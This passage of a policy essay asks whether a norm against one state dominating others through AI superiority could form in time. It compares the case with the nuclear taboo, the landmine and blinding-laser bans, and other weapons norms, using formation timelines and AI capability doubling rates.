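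Visible harm seems to matter most when a norm is forming. The neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon meant to kill people with radiation while doing relatively little damage to buildings. Schelling (2005) writes in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* that opponents feared it partly because it looked benign, which might tempt governments to use it and blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. That line already existed, and people were willing to defend it against a less destructive weapon. A norm against domination would have to start without an established line. The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers future inventions only if their destructive effect is comparable to that of the atomic bomb or the other weapons it lists, and an operation that switched off a country's power grid for a day would probably not qualify.

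A serious AI accident would be visible, but it might not turn people against using AI for domination. People frightened by a machine out of control could well ask for more state control over AI, which would not stop a state from using it for conquest.

### Alternatives and practice

American leaders could do without nuclear weapons more easily because they had other ways to fight. Schelling adds that both Cold War alliances spent heavily on those alternatives. Throughout the 1960s the Soviet Union denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it bought aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless if war was bound to become nuclear. Schelling considers this spending a form of arms control that neither side acknowledged.

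A country with powerful AI would also have alternatives to domination. Patell and Guest suggest that it could outgrow its rivals economically, and that the rivals would share some of the benefits, such as progress against disease. This is the cause most clearly present for AI. But economic growth is a poor substitute for control over a rival, whereas conventional bombs could often destroy the same targets as nuclear ones. Growth would satisfy a leader who wanted wealth, but a leader who wanted safety would also need good defences, and neither would satisfy a leader who wanted obedience from rivals.

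AI gives states fewer occasions to practise restraint. Schelling read President Johnson's remark about 19 years without nuclear use as implying that the United States had an investment in that record. No state has held decisive AI superiority, so none has a comparable record, but smaller leads could offer some practice. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. China Books Review's *Before parity* urged the United States not to rush to exploit the resulting lead. It proposed a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crossed a defined threshold, and called for China to promise the same restraint if it took the lead.

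Habits like this might grow into an obligation, as Tannenwald thinks happened with nuclear non-use even where the original reasons were practical. However, the commentary assumes that the American lead is temporary, and cites the view of Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months. Restraint is prudent for a state that expects rivals to catch up so soon, so it is weak evidence of how the same state would act with a permanent lead. Restraint is also hard to observe, because outsiders cannot count the networks a government chose not to attack, whereas everyone would have known if the United States had exploded a nuclear weapon in Vietnam.

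### No moment of use

The nuclear taboo could cover every nuclear explosion because the world had little need of them. Engineers once proposed using nuclear explosives to dig canals, harbours and new river beds. Schelling says the decisive argument against these projects was that they would get people used to nuclear explosions. The world lost little by abandoning the projects, which helped keep nuclear explosions rare. Nobody could protect a norm about AI in the same way, by keeping AI rare.

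Nuclear technology also has a fairly clear division between civilian and military activity. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so either activity is a warning sign. Klyman and Piliero find no such division in AI, because a system that helps scientists develop medicines could also help someone make a poison.

Suppose a country's lead in AI grows over ten years. It uses AI to design drugs and computer chips, and its economy outgrows its rivals' economies. It improves its missile defences and gets better at tracking submarines. Foreign companies and ministries come to depend on its models, and its spies use AI to map other countries' power and communications networks. Then it tells a neighbour to close a foreign military base or lose access to its models. Finally, it orders its main rival to dismantle its missiles.

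Governments already do most of these things without AI, usually without breaking any law. The final order is plainly an act of domination, but by then the rival cannot resist it, and anyone who had objected earlier would have seemed to be complaining about ordinary success. No one could name the day the country began to "use" its superiority, because a large advantage affects negotiations even when it isn't mentioned. Everyone could identify zero as the limit for nuclear weapons, but zero AI is not realistic, and any higher limit would be as arbitrary as a permitted bomb yield.

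A norm could instead attach to what a state does to another country, whatever tools it uses. Schelling gives examples of limits in war that do not depend on the type of weapon. In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb airbases in China. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that the raids would count as coming from North Korea. He also thinks sending one company of American infantry to help Israel would look like greater participation than sending $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. These limits depend on territory and nationality, which AI does not abolish.

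They work best for aircraft and soldiers, though. Intruders constantly cross borders through computer networks, and Dumbacher notes that a bystander cannot see information technology in use. An attack on a pipeline used to require physical force and could signal the start of a wider conflict, but intruders can now attempt one by computer. Schelling warns that an official who dislikes a limit, as Dulles did, may try to wear it down on occasions when little is at stake. AI would create many more such occasions.

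### Nobody left to punish

According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a government that breaks the nuclear taboo might face military retaliation, devastating economic sanctions, loss of standing and long-term efforts by other states to balance against it. A state that dominated all its rivals through AI would have little to fear from most of these. The dominated countries could not retaliate or form a hostile alliance, and they could impose sanctions only if the dominant state let them. The dominant state would still lose standing, but that would deter only a leader who cared about it.

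The fear of precedent would disappear too, and might even become a reason to dominate. Using a nuclear bomb makes a state more likely to suffer a nuclear attack later, while dominating everyone through AI makes it less likely that a rival will dominate it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a nuclear attack would be a loss of 100 for a state, and that using the bomb today would raise its chance of suffering one later from 5% to 30%. The precedent adds 25 to the state's expected loss, so it holds back unless it would gain more than that by using the bomb. Now suppose that a state close to decisive AI superiority sees a 20% chance of a rival dominating it one day, which would also be a loss of 100. Dominating everyone first would cut that chance to 1%, reducing the state's expected loss by 19, on top of anything else it gains.

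The leader would have to be confident that its lead would last, and for now it has good reason to expect others to catch up. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, and they describe development as spread across tens of firms and countries. They regard this spread as a problem because it makes the technology hard to contain. The spread also makes permanent superiority harder to achieve, which gives every leader a reason to worry about how the next one will behave.

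Outsiders who pressed for the nuclear taboo had some leverage because Washington needed its allies, just as Moscow needed Indian and Chinese customers in 2022. Outsiders also have leverage over the countries leading in AI, because no government has a monopoly on the chips, skilled people and scientific knowledge that advanced models require. A state that no longer needed any of these from abroad could ignore outside pressure.

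Partial domination would leave more countries able to punish the dominating state. A state strong enough to subdue a small neighbour, but not its main rivals, could still face sanctions and hostile alliances. Other countries could enforce a norm most easily in these smaller cases, and a state that went unpunished once would have less reason to expect resistance the next time.

### If the first violation succeeds

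Schelling asked whether the tradition of not using nuclear weapons could have "mended itself" once broken. If Truman had used the bomb against the Chinese in Korea, Nixon might have felt less bound by the record in 1970. If Nixon had used it in Vietnam, the Soviets might have used it in Afghanistan, or Thatcher in the Falklands. Schelling answered that nobody knows. Another use might have renewed the horror of Hiroshima, or it might have convinced governments that nuclear weapons were an effective way to win small wars.

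Either way, independent governments and campaigners would still have existed to draw a conclusion and act on it. The norm against poison gas became much stronger after armies used gas on a large scale. If one state dominated all the others, there might be nobody left who could restore the norm it had broken.

A norm against domination would therefore need to be more reliable than most norms. Suppose twenty leaders in succession are able to dominate the world, and each has an independent 98% chance of refusing to. The probability that all twenty refuse is about 67%. A nuclear norm with the same odds would be just as likely to fail, but the survivors could try to repair it.

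This assumes that domination would last. Empires have broken up, often because their officials and soldiers stopped obeying. AI might make control more durable by replacing those people, but nobody has tested that. A first attempt at domination might also fail. A state might overestimate its lead, issue an ultimatum, and find that its rival still had working missiles and was willing to use them. If the crisis ended without a nuclear war, it might give campaigners a frightening event to point to, as Hiroshima and the Bravo test did, and governments would still be free to respond.

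Nobody can plan on a fortunate failure, so the norm would have to condemn something that happens before domination is complete.

### Which act to forbid

A prohibition is more likely to work if outsiders can quickly recognise a violation, verify who committed it, and distinguish it from ordinary activity that nobody wants to stop. The ban on nuclear use easily meets all three conditions, while the prohibitions proposed for AI meet them less well.

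| Prohibition | Can outsiders recognise a violation? | Can they verify it? | Can they separate it from ordinary activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conquest aided by AI | Yes for an invasion, no for a gradual loss of independence | The conquest, yes, but AI's part in it only with difficulty | Yes, though nearly every future war will involve some AI |
| No AI-enabled attack on another state's nuclear forces or command systems | Yes if weapons are destroyed, no for a hidden intrusion | Sometimes afterwards, rarely beforehand | Fairly well, apart from spying and submarine tracking |
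| No ultimatum backed by AI superiority | Yes if either side makes it public | The demand, yes, but the source of the pressure often not | Poorly, because strength affects all bargaining |

The first prohibition would mostly repeat the UN Charter's ban on conquest. Adding "aided by AI" would only let an aggressor dispute whether AI had aided it. Klyman and Piliero recommend limiting behaviour instead of technology, and cite the agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships at sea. They argue that the agreement is more durable as technology changes because it limits what ships do. Their other precedent, the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, is less encouraging, since *Before parity* still alleges wholesale Chinese cyber espionage.

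A ban on attacking nuclear forces and command systems comes closest to a clear line. The targets are few, and no civilian has a lawful reason to break into another country's launch system. Every nuclear-armed state would benefit, because its ability to retaliate protects it from domination.

Governments and researchers already treat nuclear command as a special case. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls it the clearest red line for military AI, and the Biden administration secured a commitment with China that only humans would control nuclear weapons. But these rules restrict only how a state uses AI with its own weapons. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that existing initiatives have focused mainly on human control of nuclear decisions. A ban on attacking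 another state's arsenal would be a different rule, because humans could carry out such an attack while remaining fully in control of their own weapons.

Compliance with the rule would also be hard to check. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recognises the difficulty of verifying international agreements on AI and recommends limits that states impose on themselves, which would do little to reassure a rival. Spying could be hard to tell from preparing an attack, since navies already track each other's submarines and an intruder who has entered a command network to listen may also be able to disable it. A state could also defeat retaliation without attacking anything, by building missile defences good enough to stop it. The rule would protect only countries with nuclear weapons, which might encourage others to get them. *Before parity* raises the concern that countries unable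 to match the leaders' AI will look to nuclear weapons.

A ban on ultimatums would cover the easiest route to domination, but a powerful state seldom needs to state the threat behind its demands. It is easier to judge what a state demands than where the pressure comes from. A much stronger country that demands lower tariffs is still engaged in ordinary bargaining, but one that demands control of another country's army is not.

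A more usable rule would combine the better parts of these proposals. It might forbid states to strike first, by any means, at another state's nuclear forces or their command systems, or to demand under threat that another state surrender control of its government, territory or armed forces. Each violation would happen at an identifiable moment, and nobody would have to prove that AI was involved. States would also have to take responsibility for their companies' actions, as the Outer Space Treaty already requires for activities in space.

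This definition would condemn some existing options for a nuclear first strike, so the United States and others would probably resist it. It would need a self-defence exception to permit demands like the Allies' demand for Japan's surrender in 1945, and an ambitious state would claim that exception. It also leaves out gradual domination, in which a country keeps its formal independence and its army but can no longer refuse anything important. The nuclear taboo is similarly narrow, since it allows states to threaten to use nuclear weapons.

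### Objections

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Many critics consider the comparison misleading, and Hatz lists their usual objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. She replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps identify successful nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

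That justifies studying the nuclear case, but not predicting from it. Hatz also reports other scholars' warnings that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that the nuclear case is only one case. If nuclear weapons acquired a taboo partly because they explode, we can learn more from their history about what a norm for AI would lack than about whether one will form. Eoin McNamara (2024) is more hopeful, and argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the process that stigmatised nuclear weapons could also stigmatise dangerous AI practices. But he admits that AI affects so much of society that governments would struggle to agree on which dangers matter most, and suggests starting with narrow military ones.

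Another objection is that a norm would restrain only the scrupulous. If democracies observed it and dictatorships did not, it would help the people it was meant to stop. But the norm would not prevent anyone from staying ahead in AI or defending themselves, so a scrupulous state would give up only domination, which it should not want anyway. The nuclear taboo also affected people with few scruples about the bomb. Dulles resented it but still had to take it into account. Schelling doubts that Soviet leaders even considered using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, although they faced a costly and humiliating defeat there.

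This reply is weaker for a state that already has decisive superiority. Dulles had to consider allies he needed, but a dictator who needed no allies would have to consider only the people around him. The norm would have to take effect before a state gained that superiority, by making engineers, suppliers and friendly governments unwilling to help build the means of conquest. McNamara suggests that one power could begin with a voluntary step and press others to match it, and thinks the European Union is the most likely to do so, partly because it is behind. The European Union may be the most likely to go first, but its promise not to dominate would mean little if it lacked the ability to dominate.

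The most uncomfortable objection is that domination by a decent government might be better than continued rivalry. Rivals may fight a nuclear war, or rush to build dangerous AI systems for fear of coming second. A single dominant power could end the race. If rivalry were very likely to end in catastrophe and the dominant state were reliably good, it would be hard to argue for rivalry.

But the government that stood to gain would be the one judging in advance whether both conditions held. Its successors might be worse, and nobody outside could remove them. The attempt could also start the war it was meant to prevent, since rivals would have strong reason to attack first. A norm against domination would not rule out a world authority that countries joined freely, although the Baruch plan shows how hard it is for the strongest state to make a fair offer. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues,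 who concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance.

The nuclear taboo applies even to explosions with a good purpose. In the 1970s some engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea unanimously and without argument, because to them "even 'good' thermonuclear explosions were bad". They may have rejected a useful source of power, but because they refused to consider the purpose, nobody could weaken the norm by offering a sufficiently attractive one.

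## How quickly a norm could form

A norm against domination would have to be in place before any state could dominate the others. Whether that is possible depends on how long norms take to form and on how soon AI could give someone decisive superiority, if it ever does. Earlier weapons norms offer a rough guide to how long norms take. The timing of AI superiority is much harder to estimate, because the best evidence is a trend that may not last.

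### From advocates to habit

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published the standard account of how norms spread. In their account, a norm starts with advocates, or "norm entrepreneurs", who persuade governments that a practice they regard as normal is wrong. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found what became the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Advocates usually need an organisation to work through, and they always have to compete with existing norms.

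Once the advocates have won over enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink say this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states adopt it. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, so a country that neither makes nor uses landmines is not critical to banning them.

In the cascade that follows the tipping point, governments adopt the norm quickly, often without any pressure at home. They do so because they want to belong and want other governments to regard them as legitimate, and because their leaders want people to think well of them. In the last stage the norm becomes a habit. Soldiers and lawyers learn it in training, and hardly anyone debates it.

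The norm of women's suffrage spread slowly at first, then much faster. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the first American women's rights convention, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. But Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of when a norm will start to spread quickly, and many norms never do.

The critical states for a norm against domination through AI would be the few that might gain decisive AI superiority, currently the United States and possibly China. Adoption by a third of the world's states would mean little, since most of them could never dominate anyone.

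### Eight weapons norms

The dates in the table are judgments. Each interval runs from an early proposal by governments or an organised campaign to the point when most of the governments concerned had endorsed the norm. The interval for nuclear non-use ends with President Johnson's 1964 campaign speech. The third column gives the number of four-month periods in each interval, because one recent estimate is that the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months.

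| Norm | Proposal to wide acceptance | Four-month doublings | Did it come before use? | Have major powers complied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-use | 1946–1964 | 54 | No | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | 1899–1925 | 78 | Yes, but armies broke it in 1915 | Mostly, with serious exceptions |
| Landmines | 1992–1997 | 15 | No | The United States, Russia and China did not join |
| Blinding lasers | 1986–1995 | 27 | Largely | Apparently |
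| Destructive anti-satellite tests | 1978–2022 | 132 | After tests, before any attack in war | The United States since 2022; Russia and China voted against |
| Cyber operations | 1998–2015 | 51 | No | Often not |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013–, not yet accepted | About 40 so far | No | There is no agreed rule |
| Human control over nuclear launch | 2022–2024, among four nuclear states | 6 | Apparently | They say so, but nobody can check |

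The history of poison gas suggests that an early rule may not hold. In 1899 most of the European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and let the wind carry it to the enemy trenches, which arguably complied with the wording of the agreement. Revulsion at the mass use of gas in that war led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned it again. The United States took another fifty years to ratify the protocol. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against armies that could not retaliate with gas. The main European powers could retaliate, and they did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. This is a discouraging precedent for a norm against domination through AI, which would have to work when nobody can retaliate.

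A full ban on possessing chemical weapons, with inspectors, came into force only in 1997. Its inspectors have since overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international limits on AI.

The landmine ban formed faster than any other norm that most of the world has accepted. Campaigners could show people the victims, and armies could manage without the weapon. Supporters also stopped negotiating in a forum where any government could block them, and in late 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to write one separately. By May 1997 about 60 states supported it, roughly a third of the world's states. Britain and France, which both made mines, began supporting it in the middle of that year, and about 120 states signed the treaty that December. But the treaty depends on governments feeling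 safe without the weapon. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it.

The ban on blinding lasers is the best example of banning a weapon before it was in regular use. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in 1986, and the Red Cross collected medical evidence on what it would mean to send home large numbers of blinded soldiers. The United States, which had been developing such weapons, dropped its opposition in 1995, and the ban was adopted that year. It covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies gave up very little and kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

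Washington and Moscow first negotiated about anti-satellite weapons in 1978 but reached no agreement. The norm against destructive tests spread quickly after Russia blew up one of its own satellites in November 2021 and the debris forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests with missiles, and in December 155 states backed the same commitment at the United Nations. An AI capability that doubles every four months would double only twice in those eight months. However, the United States had more satellites to lose than anyone else and had already shown in 2008 that it could hit one.

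Cyber operations are closer to what domination through AI might look like. Russia first raised the subject at the UN in 1998, and in December 2015 governments endorsed a set of voluntary norms, including one against damaging each other's critical infrastructure. That same month, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The norm had gained formal support without much effect on how states behaved. Dumbacher notes that arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or use that others can see, and a network intrusion offers none of these.

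The norm of human control over nuclear launch has developed fastest. Britain, France and the United States committed to it in 2022, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in 2024. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council in November 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest "with human beings alone", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the promise requires no sacrifice from a president or party leader, because it confirms his own authority.

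Norms on blinding lasers, anti-satellite tests and nuclear launch decisions formed quickly, at least in the final stage, when the states that mattered gave up something they could do without. These cases are less encouraging for a norm against domination through AI, because a state close to decisive superiority would be giving up control over its rivals.

Rules can also begin weakly and grow stronger. Carl Robichaud, who runs grant-making on nuclear weapons at the charity Longview Philanthropy, argues this in Asterisk, using the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Robichaud writes that the treaty was at first "more signal than barrier". Governments tightened the rules after India's nuclear test in 1974, and again after inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi programme following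 the 1991 Gulf War. The process took three decades, and he tells people working on AI not to despair if the first rules look weak.

His advice suits dangers that give repeated warnings, which domination might not.

### Autonomous weapons and AI red lines in late 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A campaign against them began in 2013, and governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In September, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York urged governments to start negotiating one in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

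At the November conference, the treaty's 128 member states gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports, and one objection is enough to block a decision under the treaty's consensus rule. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed treaty negotiations. After the proposal failed, Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

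The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". It is some progress, since the experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the conference and governments have now told them to write one. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN committee had backed negotiations the month before.

That is 84% of the UN's members, far above Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one-third. The norm has still not cascaded, so numbers alone are not enough. The states that build the most advanced weapons are missing, and they have less reason to join now that armies are using autonomous systems. Supporters could follow the landmine campaign and write their own treaty, but it would bind mainly countries that already agree.

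Support for norms can also fall. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 non-binding principles, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. About 60, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer text at earlier summits. Some governments were uneasy about the more concrete wording, and others hesitated because of tension between Washington and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears being the only one to observe them.

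The campaign for AI red lines began in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. It has signatures from more than 300 prominent people, among them 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also held six workshops in five countries within six months, and says that participants kept naming the same six dangers:

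- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

Domination of one state by another is not on the list.

By late November 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted by the end of the year. In September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, had called for common standards and asked UN members to explore a new institution to set and verify them. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage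 AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In effect, this gives them until late 2027 to produce something looser than the campaign wanted.

Some activists, including Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch, oppose pursuing a worldwide agreement. Spielkamp says it would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He would rather see existing laws enforced now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). That might make companies more careful, but it would do little to restrain a government, because the government decides whom to prosecute.

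### Doublings and leads

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates fall between these two rates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute found a similar one using a stricter standard of success.

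In May, METR estimated that one model could do tasks that would take a person 16 hours or more. If that length doubled every four months for five years, the time the landmine ban took, it would grow about 33,000-fold, and AI systems could do tasks that would take one person some 260 years of full-time work. At the slower rate since 2019, it would double only nine times in five years, and the tasks would take a person about five years. The experts drafting rules for autonomous weapons have two years. At the four-month rate, that is enough time for six doublings, which would lengthen the tasks from two working days to about six months.

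None of these figures is a forecast. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Progress could slow if developers ran short of chips, electricity or money, and no trend of this kind could continue for the 54 doublings in the nuclear row. Task length is also a poor measure of power, because a system can be capable of six months of programming without having built a missile defence. The count supports only the conclusion that most weapons norms took longer to form than AI has recently taken to change drastically.

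AI leads are also shorter than most of these intervals. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more, and the company's founder expected rivals to match its Mythos model within six to twelve months. Anthropic would like the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but even that would be shorter than any interval in the table except the two years for nuclear launch.

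A lead in months implies a rough gap in ability. If the leader and its rival are on the same trend and the length of tasks their systems can do doubles every four months, a lead of *L* months means the leader's systems can do tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long as the rival's. A lead of six months gives a factor of 2.8, twelve months gives 8, and 24 months gives 64.

### Short leads and fast ones

A government with a lead of six months and a factor of 2.8 almost certainly could not dominate a nuclear-armed rival. It can therefore promise not to without giving anything up, and nobody learns whether it would keep the promise if it gained the ability to break it. Its rival also expects to catch up soon, so a campaign against domination seems aimed at something that won't happen.

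A lead that grew quickly would create the opposite problem. If AI systems took over most AI research and the doubling time fell from four months to one, a leader six months ahead would see its advantage grow from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 64 once both sides were on the faster trend, even though it would still be only six months ahead. The danger might then be obvious, but diplomats would have only months to build a norm, and every norm in the table took years. The quickest, the pledge on nuclear launch, took two years and is still only a promise, too recent to have become a habit.

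So the norm would have to form while the danger still looked remote. The laser ban shows that governments can sometimes act that early, at least when they give up little. A lead that grew slowly, over ten years or more, would be the most favourable case, because it would leave time to campaign, agree a treaty and get some practice in following it. But nobody could say when such a lead had turned from ordinary success into domination, so campaigners might have no alarming event to help them win support in that time.

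A norm against domination through AI lacks an organised campaign as well as time. Bostrom asked in 2014 whether a group with a decisive advantage would hold back, and twelve years is longer than it took to ban either landmines or blinding lasers. There are books and papers on the subject, but no equivalent of the landmine campaign, which had an organisation, a simple demand and governments to sponsor it.

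Advocates could shorten the process by extending norms that governments already accept, such as the ban on conquest, instead of starting a new one. Because so few states are critical, an agreement between two leaders could do more than the votes of 163 governments. An American president could also make a promise first, as Biden did on anti-satellite missile tests. But a promise made this quickly might have few supporters. After the first UN resolution on atomic weapons, it took 18 years before a president expected to win votes by warning against their use.

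### Signs that a norm is forming

Signatures are easy to count, but the cyber norms show how little they can mean. Better signs would come from officials, officers and engineers in the countries that might gain superiority. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

- Officials justify themselves by the norm. A government would explain why its lead did not threaten other countries' independence, and which uses it had ruled out. In late 2026 American officials could still call for dominance in AI without offering any such explanation.
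- Talk of domination has a price. Allies cancel visits, voters complain, or a minister has to take back a remark, as Truman's staff had to after his press conference in 1950.
- The norm enters routine. Military manuals, purchasing contracts and model specifications mention it, and officers learn it in training.
- Officials complain about it in private. Dulles's irritation with the "tabu" is among the best evidence that one existed in 1953. Historians had to wait decades for those minutes, though leaks and memoirs might appear sooner.
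- Planners hide what they are doing from colleagues, as Nixon's aides did with their nuclear studies. This shows that the norm is strong enough to cause embarrassment, though perhaps not strong enough to stop the plan.
- Somebody gives something up for it. A government might warn a rival about a flaw in its power grid that it could have kept for an attack, or refuse a demand that it was strong enough to make.

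Something like the last sign has appeared, though on a different subject. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the American military restricted domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the company refused to lift these limits, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits. The company risked real money, and the employees made a demand their employers might not have welcomed. Neither restriction would stop a government from using AI to dominate another country, as long as it avoided mass surveillance of its own citizens and kept a person in charge of the weapons.
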